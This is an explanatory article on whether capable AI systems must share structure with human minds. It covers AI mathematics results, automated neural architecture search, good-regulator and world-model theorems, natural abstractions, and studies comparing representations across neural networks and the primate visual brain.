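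Abstract mathematics should suit a specialized architecture, since it has exact rules and is far from the tasks humans evolved to do. Transformers, however, looked badly suited to it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years earlier people were mocking leading AI models for failing to multiply numbers reliably.

By mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In the second half of 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder considers the models superhuman at finding solutions to such problems. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists some of the earlier results, including a disproof in July of the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten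 advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science and put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of further papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. Of these, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 78 (21%) were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements. The model used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result, so it did not need the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

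OpenAI attributed its ten August results to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". Astra, like Anthropic's Claude, belongs to a family of general-purpose models, so a system evidently does not have to be built only for mathematics to be extremely good at it. If excellence in abstract mathematics required giving up everyday abilities, as Sotala thought it might, we would expect such results to come from specialist systems.

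Conclusions about architecture are much harder to draw because neither company has disclosed the design of the models it used. They may be ordinary transformers, or their developers may have added recurrent parts, new kinds of attention or latent reasoning, in which the model works through multiple steps internally instead of writing them out as text. A model can also have a general architecture but specialised training, for example if its developers rewarded it for solving huge numbers of mathematical problems. Prompts and additional software may contribute too. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

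The proofs also can't show whether a specialised architecture would do better. To find out, someone would have to train two architectures on the same data with the same compute and compare them. Teney and colleagues did this on a very small scale and found that standard transformers learn arithmetic poorly. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because a large language model can write out a long addition digit by digit or run a program to do it, so a weakness in the architecture need not limit the whole system. The weakness may still make learning slower and take more compute than necessary.

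### What automated searches find

People designed all of these architectures, so the similarities between them may reflect engineers' habits as well as the demands of the tasks. Automated searches might find stranger designs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose architectures, write the code, train the networks and analyse the results. It worked on linear attention, a family of designs that keep a running summary of fixed size, much as a recurrent network does, instead of comparing every pair of items. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The search started from DeltaNet, an existing design in this family.

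ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on small networks, and 1,350 of the resulting designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of them at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained the five most promising with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% on 14 tests of language and knowledge, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, and the weakest of the five beat it by only 0.07. All five trained more slowly than the human designs and needed considerably more memory.

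The new designs drew heavily on familiar ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. About 52% came from a library they had compiled from some 100 human papers, 38% came from the system's analysis of its own experiments, and 10% were original. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was 6.6%. These designs relied mostly on two familiar components, convolutions and gates, which control how much of a signal passes through. They rarely used exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

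The system's design rules carried over to some extent: when it applied them to three related families, average scores rose by between 0.14 and 2.05 points. But this is limited evidence that good designs converge, because the search favoured familiar results. New designs were modifications of the ten highest-scoring ones so far, and the system drew on human papers for ideas. It also discarded any network whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that information about the answers had leaked into its input. This was a sensible precaution, but it would also have excluded a real improvement of that size. Because the objective was to predict human text, the search could not show what suits a task remote from human life.

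*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system that was applied to a more varied set of 17 tasks, including fluid flow through porous material, distances within proteins, DNA sequences and the outcome of chess games. A language model first designs a network for the task. It then divides the network into at most 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative parts for each. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the best combination.

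AgentNAS beat the published alternatives, including designs by human experts, on 11 of the 17 tasks. The researchers had hidden the subject of seven tasks from the language model, which identified only one of them, chess. Separate tests on six tasks suggest that architecture made a real difference. When Jeong and colleagues took the language model's first proposed network and tuned only its training settings, such as the learning rate, results improved on all six tasks. Searching for a better architecture as well improved them far more on five of the six.

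The evolutionary stage was less reliable. On one image task, it cut the error from 45% to 39% in the main experiment, but over ten repeats the average error fell only from 47% to 45%. The improvement was statistically significant on only three of the six repeated tasks.

The chess task gives a small example of convergence. Three language models proposed very different starting networks: one with a separate branch for each type of piece, a transformer, and a convolutional network. The branched network already had gates, and evolution added gates to the other two. It also gave the transformer small convolutions, which let it combine information from neighbouring squares. But evolution could add these parts only because the language models, which had learned from human research, had included them among the options.

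Twenty slots with eight alternatives each allow about 10^18 combinations, but they can contain only parts that the language model wrote. In the fluid-flow task, one model's alternatives for the most important layers all mixed information in the same way, and evolution found no improvement. Another model's alternatives included a simpler kind of layer, which evolution selected, and the network improved.

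Researchers can widen the space of possible designs by letting a search build networks from basic operations, but good designs then become harder to find. Jeong and colleagues compared random search in AgentNAS's space with random search in the broader space of einspace, an earlier system. On a task with tiled images, the best design had an error of 11% after 160 attempts in AgentNAS's space, compared with 69% after 1,000 attempts in einspace's. Starting near human designs therefore gives a search a large practical advantage, and if such a search finds no designs unlike ours, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

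## Structure that any capable system may be forced to have

Several researchers have tried to prove that any system that performs well enough must have certain internal structure, usually a model of its surroundings. Such a proof would cover even designs that no search has tried. If the researchers are right, an AI built for goals remote from human life would share at least that structure with people.

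### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is a famous early attempt to identify structure that any capable system must have. The paper, from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, argued that anything that controls a system well has to model it. It concluded that a brain, to the extent that it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

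In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A thermostat, for example, responds to a cold room by heating it. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measured this variation by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

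Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If it always picked the response leading to whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would vary less. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore never mixes responses in this way. It may still alternate between responses that have the same outcome, but this serves no purpose. Without that needless variation, each state has exactly one response:

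response = *h*(state).

In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping *h*. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but called those regulators unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the paper's title was badly misleading. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he pointed out that the regulator in the proof can see the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied the state would count as a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that a regulator that did the same thing in every state could also count. The proof shows only that the best regulator doesn't need to act at random, which is much weaker than the claim in the title.

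Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that kept them clean on half of all days would have an entropy of one bit, while one that did nothing and left them filthy every day would have an entropy of zero and so count as better. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular. That reading is consistent with the mathematics, but it makes the theorem less relevant to intelligence.

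*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial. The theorem covers a doorstop, with a single belief that never changes, as well as a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. It therefore cannot show that a capable system has a rich model.

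Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator must store a model of the system it regulates. For example, a scout might survey a valley in the morning and learn only in the afternoon whether the task is to find water, avoid a flood or build a road. The scout has to make the best possible decision from notes that are as short as possible. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the notes must contain exactly what the survey revealed about the valley, in the form of a probability for each state it might be in. If the task were always to find water, the notes could leave out where to build a road.

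### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that general agents need an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without one, and that the world is its own best model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use "world model" for quite different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probabilities that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

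They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state and never acts at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal that consists of up to *n* steps in order, or of a choice between such sequences. It succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

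Nothing here concerns the agent's architecture, training or origin, so the result applies equally to animals and machines that meet the conditions.

The proof recovers the probabilities from how the agent acts when given either-or goals. Suppose a robot has learned to push a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An outsider gives it this goal: *either* go left first and then have the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes, *or* go right first and then have it open more than *r* times. The robot's first move commits it to one of the two. The table shows what the best possible robot would do.

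| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches from right to left at *r* = 3. It would switch there only if the door's chance of opening were between about 26% and 36%, so the outsider has learned roughly what chance the robot's behaviour implies. With 100 pushes, a switch at *r* = 30 would narrow the range to 29.6%–30.6%. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the outsider can reconstruct the whole world model without looking inside the robot.

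An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that if the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For the sticky door and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048 if the agent can handle goals of 201 steps, and 0.015 if it can handle 2,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one on goals of 2,001 steps must still be accurate to within 0.046. But for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error bound for *δ* = 0.1 and 2,001 steps is also about 0.001, so such an agent could treat the event as impossible. Two competent agents may therefore have quite different views of rare events.

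The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose an agent has to open a gate with its next action, and one lever works 90% of the time and another 20%. The agent only needs to know which lever is better to choose well. It would make the same choice if the chances were 9% and 2%. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for such goals. Such an agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to perform well.

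*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided *δ* is below 0.5, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The second extension covers only goals about the true state of the world, even if the agent can't tell whether it has reached them. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know how the world works.

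Richens and colleagues suggest that a world model learned from simple navigation could support planning, imagination and social understanding, without the social pressures that some theories use to explain these abilities in people. This is possible, but their theorem proves only that an agent's choices encode the information in such a model, and they note that the agent need not use that information to plan.

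### What the tasks have to test

Wentworth calls results of this kind selection theorems. They derive properties of a system's internal structure from the fact that a process such as evolution or training has selected it for good performance. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved several such theorems that require good performance only on average.

Memory may be one such structure. Suppose two situations look identical now but have different histories. A certain event has an 80% chance of happening after the first history and a 20% chance after the second. An agent that remembers which history occurred can bet correctly 80% of the time. An agent that doesn't remember must bet the same way in both situations, so if they are equally common, it will be right only half the time. To do well on such bets, an agent therefore needs a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

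Nayebi applies the same reasoning to conditions that change which action is best. A system facing such changes has to track the current condition, which Nayebi compares to the way emotions influence attention and action in animals. The comparison is loose, since a heating system with summer and winter settings also tracks its current condition. Nayebi also derives a form of modularity, but it only requires memory to preserve the information needed for each group of tasks. The information doesn't have to be stored in separate parts such as the modules in Clune and colleagues' networks.

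All these conclusions depend on the system's tasks. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A network that only predicts protein structures may need a detailed model of molecular forces, but these theorems give no reason to expect it to model rooms, animals or people. Only systems that have to be competent in the everyday world are forced to have a broad, human-like model of it.

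### Trees and betrayal

Even a complete world model leaves open which concepts a system uses. Richens and colleagues' theorem starts from a given list of states, which could be positions of atoms or rooms with doors. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis conjectures that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so many different learners will arrive at the same concepts, including many of ours. A litre of air contains about 25 sextillion molecules, but its temperature, pressure and composition are nearly enough to predict its effect on anything some distance away. A learner that cannot track every molecule has good reason to use these summaries.

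Trees are a common everyday example. Someone who sees bark and leaves can predict wood, roots and growth rings. The pattern recurs all over the Earth, and an alien visitor who paid attention to plants would probably notice it. But the visitor might draw the boundary elsewhere, for instance by counting tall bamboo as a tree. People also evolved among trees and had uses for them, so the fact that humans have the concept is weak evidence that every learner would. People may also have overlooked other patterns that are equally useful for prediction. Scientists worked out the concept of entropy only in the nineteenth century, although the pattern had always existed.

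The hypothesis also assumes that the learner has limited computing power. A learner that could simulate every particle would not need the concept of a tree. As Griffiths argued, AI systems have looser limits than people do, so some may be able to use finer distinctions where people need a summary.

The concept of betrayal seems to depend much more on human minds. It involves trust, loyalty and what people expect of each other, and an intelligence that had never encountered social creatures might not have it. This matters for AI safety because many human values depend on concepts of this kind. But an AI that deals with people has to model their minds, so it needs these concepts too. An AI negotiator that couldn't distinguish betrayal from an honest mistake, for example, would be bad at predicting what the injured party will do next.

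The reply is convincing about prediction, and it makes the difference between trees and betrayal seem smaller. An AI that never deals with people may not need the concept of betrayal, just as one that never deals with plants may not need the concept of a tree. But an AI's concepts may still not match human ones exactly. The negotiator might distinguish a dozen kinds of broken trust without grouping them as people do, and it could recognise all of them without objecting to any.

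### Two programs with the same map

Four towns lie along a road in the order A, B, C, D. One program stores the three stretches of road between neighbouring towns and searches for a route whenever someone asks for directions. Another program stores only a table with 12 entries, one for each combination of start and destination. Each entry gives the next town on the way, so the entry for a journey from A to D is B.

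Both programs give the same directions for every journey. An outsider could also work out the roads from the second program's answers, because two towns are neighbours exactly when the next town on the route between them is the destination. So although the second program lists no roads, it contains the map in much the same sense that Richens and colleagues' agents contain a world model.

The difference in format still matters. If the road between B and C closes, the first program needs one deletion, while 8 of the second program's 12 entries become wrong. With 1,000 towns and 1,500 roads, the list would need 1,500 entries and the table 999,000. A machine with plenty of memory and little time might do better with the table, but a machine with little memory would need the list.

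Pressure to save memory can make formats more alike. Nayebi proved that if two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tests and store no unnecessary distinctions, their memories are the same except for how the states are labelled. But small size alone does not always determine the design. In the later paper *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studied machines that take in actions and produce outputs. In one example, a machine with four internal states behaves identically to a machine with two, and merging the four states in pairs produces the smaller machine. For some other behaviours, there is no single smallest machine to which all the others reduce. Earlier work had proved that one exists within certain restricted classes, such as machines whose internal states hold no information about the future beyond what past actions and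 outputs reveal. Cifuentes showed that, under some further conditions, the smallest machines in these classes still have nearly the same structure when their behaviour is only nearly the same. Two systems may therefore need to be the same kind of machine, as well as do the same task, before their internal states must correspond.

The wiring is even less constrained, since a silicon chip, a network of neurons or a clerk with a filing cabinet could run either route program. Motives are also unconstrained, because an ambulance driver and a bank robber can use the same map. Richens and colleagues' agent has to be good at whatever goal someone gives it, so we can't infer from its world model what it would pursue without a given goal.

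## Whether networks trained for different goals come to represent the world alike

The theorems on forced structure do not determine how a system encodes what it knows. Researchers can study this in existing networks by giving two of them the same inputs and comparing their internal activity. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' internal representations become more similar as the networks become larger and more capable, even if one learned from images and the other from text. They suggested that the networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that a single reality lies behind the many things people perceive.

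There are several reasons to expect networks trained for different goals to represent the world alike. Fewer representations are likely to work for many tasks at once than for one. Larger networks can also express solutions that smaller ones cannot, and a shared bias toward simple solutions would lead networks to the same ones. If the hypothesis held for every goal, even an AI built for a goal remote from human life would represent its surroundings much as other AIs do, and perhaps as people do. But so far researchers have tested it mostly on networks for images and text.

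### Two measures of similarity

Two networks can have layers of different sizes, and their units do not correspond one to one. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates the items in a set to one another.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares complete tables of similarities. For each network, one subtracts every unit's average activity. The similarity of two items is then the sum, over all units, of the activity for one item times the activity for the other. If *K*ᵢⱼ and *L*ᵢⱼ are the similarities of items *i* and *j* in the two networks,

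CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other, and 0 if the tables have nothing in common. Suppose the items are a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck. One network has a single unit that outputs 1 for the animals and −1 for the vehicles. Another network's single unit outputs 1 for the smaller items (dog and car) and −1 for the larger ones (wolf and truck). The CKA between these networks is 0. A third network with both units has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the others.

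The other common measure, shared nearest neighbours, ignores exact distances. For each item, researchers list the *k* items closest to it in each network and calculate the share that appears on both lists. If *k* is 10 and four of the dog's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the dog scores 40%. The final score is the average over all items. Two networks can score well on this measure and still have different overall layouts. For example, both might place wolves next to dogs, while only one places animals closer to plants than to vehicles.

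### How larger networks inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide layers can have a high CKA without having anything in common. In a wide layer filled with random numbers, each item strongly resembles itself and hardly resembles any other item. Two such layers therefore have similar tables, although neither contains any information about the items. For *n* items and two independent random layers of *d* units each, the score is roughly

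CKA ≈ *d* / (*d* + *n*).

With 1,024 items, this gives 0.16 for layers of 200 units and 0.89 for layers of 8,000. Activity in a trained network is less random, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows as layers get wider.

Shared nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level, which does not depend on width. If two networks are unrelated, each of the other *n* − 1 items is equally likely to be on the second network's list, so the expected overlap is

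*k* / (*n* − 1).

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is 10/1,023, or just under 1%.

Depth inflates both measures for a different reason. Researchers often do not know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. Comparing more pairs raises the best score, just as rolling ten dice instead of one raises the average highest roll from 3.5 to 5.8.

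Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They matched images with the wrong captions and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. If that score was 0.6, for example, a raw score of 0.7 became (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' test on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the captions to 12 language models and the images to 17 vision models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After the correction, that correlation fell to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close items showed no similarity after the correction.

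Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how close they are or on the overall layout. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The agreement on neighbours is well above chance, but it may partly reflect shared training rather than a shared reality. Two of the five vision model families came from CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, so those models had already learned from text.

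*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two differences, because shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all 1,024 items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two networks' trees share. After correction, all 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally grew with capability.

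This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it may seem. Such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. That may be why the tree scores tracked the neighbour scores so closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

In a further test, You and colleagues gave full credit for a shared neighbour or link only if both networks also placed the two items equally far apart. At one fairly lenient setting, a 10% difference in distance reduced the credit to 39%. The neighbour measure then kept 39% of its original value and the tree measure 35%. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but the scores also rose less with capability as the required match in distance became more exact. More capable networks are therefore more alike in which items they group together, but not much more alike in how far apart they place them.

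### Language models before and after the decision stage

Networks that represent inputs alike may still do different things with them. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's activity at the last word of the problem, before it wrote anything. They then divided the model's layers at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The table shows average similarities among the 14 smaller models.

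| What they compared | CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before the decision stage | 0.875 | – |
| Layers after the decision stage | 0.274 | – |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that language models converge in how they encode a problem, but not in how they work out an answer. However, their CKA scores are raw, so they are inflated in the way Gröger and colleagues describe. With only 800 problems and the 1,500 to 5,000 units per layer typical of models this size, the formula for random layers would give scores between 0.65 and 0.86 for purely random activity. Depth probably inflates the scores less, because the study reports averages instead of best matches.

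Inflation does not easily explain the drop in similarity from 0.875 to 0.274, since all the main layers of a language model have the same width. But 0.274 is far below what random activity would produce, so the real activity must vary in far fewer ways than the number of units suggests. If it varies in more ways before the decision stage than after it, the similarity expected by chance also differs between the two stages. Shuffling the problems separately for each stage would show how much of the gap is real. The paper also reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in general, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The gap is therefore a reason to doubt that similar encoding implies similar reasoning, but its size is uncertain.

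The finding that untrained models are more alike than trained ones is more secure, because the measure of shared neighbours also supports it. With five neighbours and 800 problems, two models would share only 0.6% of neighbours by chance. An untrained network probably passes on similarities already in its input, and all the models received the same problems. The finding shows that a high similarity score need not mean that two networks have learned the same thing. It doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, which is about what happens as trained networks become more capable.

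The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed, which is odd if similarity comes from representing reality correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so models that succeed have to work similarly, while science and common sense allow more ways to reach the right answer. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it.

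Models may represent the same information but make little use of it in their answers. A classifier trained on one model's activity predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed this information from a model's activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed, depending on the test.

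### Comparisons with the visual brain

Comparing networks with brains can test whether systems with entirely different origins converge on similar representations. In an influential 2014 paper, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects contain units that respond to images much as neurons do in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) notes that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained to predict their responses. This suggested that the task of recognising objects had shaped both the network and the brain.

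To compare a vision network with a brain, researchers usually record brain activity while a person or monkey looks at images. They give the network the same images and predict each recording with a weighted sum of its units' activity. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity for new images. A high score shows that the network contains the relevant information in an accessible form, but the network and the brain may still compute it differently.

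In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) measured how similarly different people's brains respond to photographs, using scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of them. They turned each person's responses into a set of points, one per photograph, then rotated one person's points to fit another's, using photographs that only one of the two had seen. They tested the fit on 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. The rotated point for a photograph was closest to the other person's point for the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance.

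Rotation preserves distances, so people's visual responses share much of their overall layout as well as their neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues found little agreement in overall layout between vision and language models. However, those models processed different kinds of input, while all eight people looked at photographs.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested what makes a network brain-like by changing one factor at a time in DINOv3, a family of vision networks that learn from images without labels. Increasing the number of weights about fiftyfold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion, raised the average match with human brain scans by only about 11%. Training mattered more, roughly tripling the largest network's match. That network came to match the brain's early visual areas quickly, but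 needed far more images to match areas at the front of the brain.

The researchers also trained three copies of one architecture on 10 million images each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, but the one trained on photographs matched the brain best in most areas, including the first visual area. The other two partly matched early visual areas, possibly because all kinds of images contain simple patterns such as edges. A network apparently needs images like those people see to match the brain more closely.

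A network can also be good at a task without closely matching the brain. Linsley and colleagues compared hundreds of vision networks with recordings of monkey neurons. More accurate networks predicted the neurons better up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but worse beyond that. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, matched the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

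The researchers think that the most accurate networks recognise objects in ways that people do not. They asked people to mark the parts of each image that helped them recognise the object, then compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Beyond a certain accuracy, the better a network performed, the less its pixels matched the human markings, and some networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. When the researchers added a training objective that rewarded matching the markings, the networks also became better at predicting the activity of monkey neurons. These architectures could therefore use more human-like features, but the original objective did not require them to.

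The decline may not be general. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 vision networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. More accurate networks still matched the brain better, but the improvements were small at high accuracy.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Linsley and colleagues used public networks trained in very different ways, traced the best match at each level of accuracy, and looked at one part of the monkey brain. Gokce and colleagues mostly used networks trained under controlled conditions, and averaged over several brain areas and datasets. The best scores can fall while the average rises slowly. Neither study suggests that networks will keep becoming much more brain-like as they get better at recognising objects.

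Gokce and colleagues also found that architecture matters most when training data are scarce. CORnet-S, a recurrent network inspired by the brain, matched the brain well after little training, while vision transformers did not. With more data the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. More data made up for a weaker inductive bias. This suggests that a network with an unbrainlike architecture can still become fairly brain-like if the data and task are suitable.

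Scores also depend on how many recordings researchers have. In most of the datasets, the match kept improving as Gokce and colleagues used more images to fit the weighted sums, even though the networks did not change. A low score can therefore result from too few recordings as well as from a difference between the network and the brain.

Behaviour and brain activity can also come apart. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, measured how closely networks matched primates' neurons and how closely they matched their mistakes, such as which objects they confuse. With training compute *C* in units of 10^13 operations, the results followed these curves:

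match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^(−0.06)

match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16)

Increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^22 operations raises the match with behaviour from 0.47 to 0.60, but the match with neurons only from 0.44 to 0.46. The curve for neurons never exceeds 0.48, while the one for behaviour approaches 1 so slowly that it would reach 0.9 only at around 10^32 operations, far more than any training run has used. If these trends continue, networks will make increasingly human-like mistakes without becoming much more brain-like inside.

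### Identical networks with different tasks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, investigated which features vision networks have in common. They gave 162 networks the same 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, then broke down each network's table of similarities between the photographs into 50 dimensions. Each dimension records how strongly every photograph shows some property, such as being food or being red. They matched each dimension with its counterparts in the other networks and scored its universality. A score of 1 means that the dimension recurs perfectly in every other network, and 0 means that it recurs no more than chance would predict.

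The highest score was 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on a single network typically gave an agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied considerably between networks. The researchers also showed people the photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. Among the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by a recognisable kind of object or idea, sometimes combined with their appearance. People could recognise no pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. But the dimensions that few networks shared contributed just as much to a network's table of similarities as the universal ones.

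The more universal a network's dimensions were, the better it also predicted the activity of monkey neurons (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out (0.76). On average, the more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted people's choices correctly 42% of the time and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The dimensions that networks share more widely are therefore modestly closer to human vision than the rest.

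The collection included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. The average universality for each type of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, while the median for all 162 networks was 0.22. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, followed by those trained on three-dimensional shape, other geometric tasks and flat image features. Among the individual tasks, object classification ranked first and removing noise from images ranked last.

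Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor, whether architecture, objective or training data, explains universality. Their results on the 25 networks suggest that the objective matters more than this implies. They found no significant effect of architecture, but the 64 networks they tested had all learned to classify the same images, which may be why those networks were similar.

The 25 networks may have scored low as a group because most of the other networks had learned from different images. But the differences among the 25 must come mainly from their tasks. Universality measures agreement with the majority, so a network that estimates distances perfectly could get a low score because most of the other networks learned to recognise objects.

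Untrained networks scored near zero in Mahner and colleagues' study, but were very much alike in Usama and Chang's. Mahner and colleagues looked for matching dimensions near the output of vision networks with many different designs, whereas Usama and Chang compared overall similarities among language models that share the same basic design. Untrained networks can be alike overall because they preserve similarities in their input, and still share no dimensions for animals or food.

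### Data and tasks that people chose

Most of these results make sense if networks become alike to the extent that their training data and tasks overlap. Networks that learn to recognise everyday objects develop similar categories, and different architectures can match the brain about equally well when they have enough of the same kind of data. Changing the task or the images makes the networks differ more. But these results do not show whether the similarities come from the world itself or from the way people present it.

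People chose almost everything these networks learned from. They photographed things that interested them, wrote captions about what they thought was worth mentioning, and labelled objects with existing words. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks mostly suit tasks that people find useful, and that their test photographs show everyday objects. A network trained on such data may resemble a human brain because it learned what people pay attention to, rather than because it learned categories that any intelligent system would need.

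A few experiments used more unusual data. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits hardly improved a network's match with primate vision. Mahner and colleagues compared four networks that differed only in their training images. The one trained on faces had a universality score of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. But digits and faces matter a great deal to people, so these results are better evidence about narrow training than about training remote from human life.

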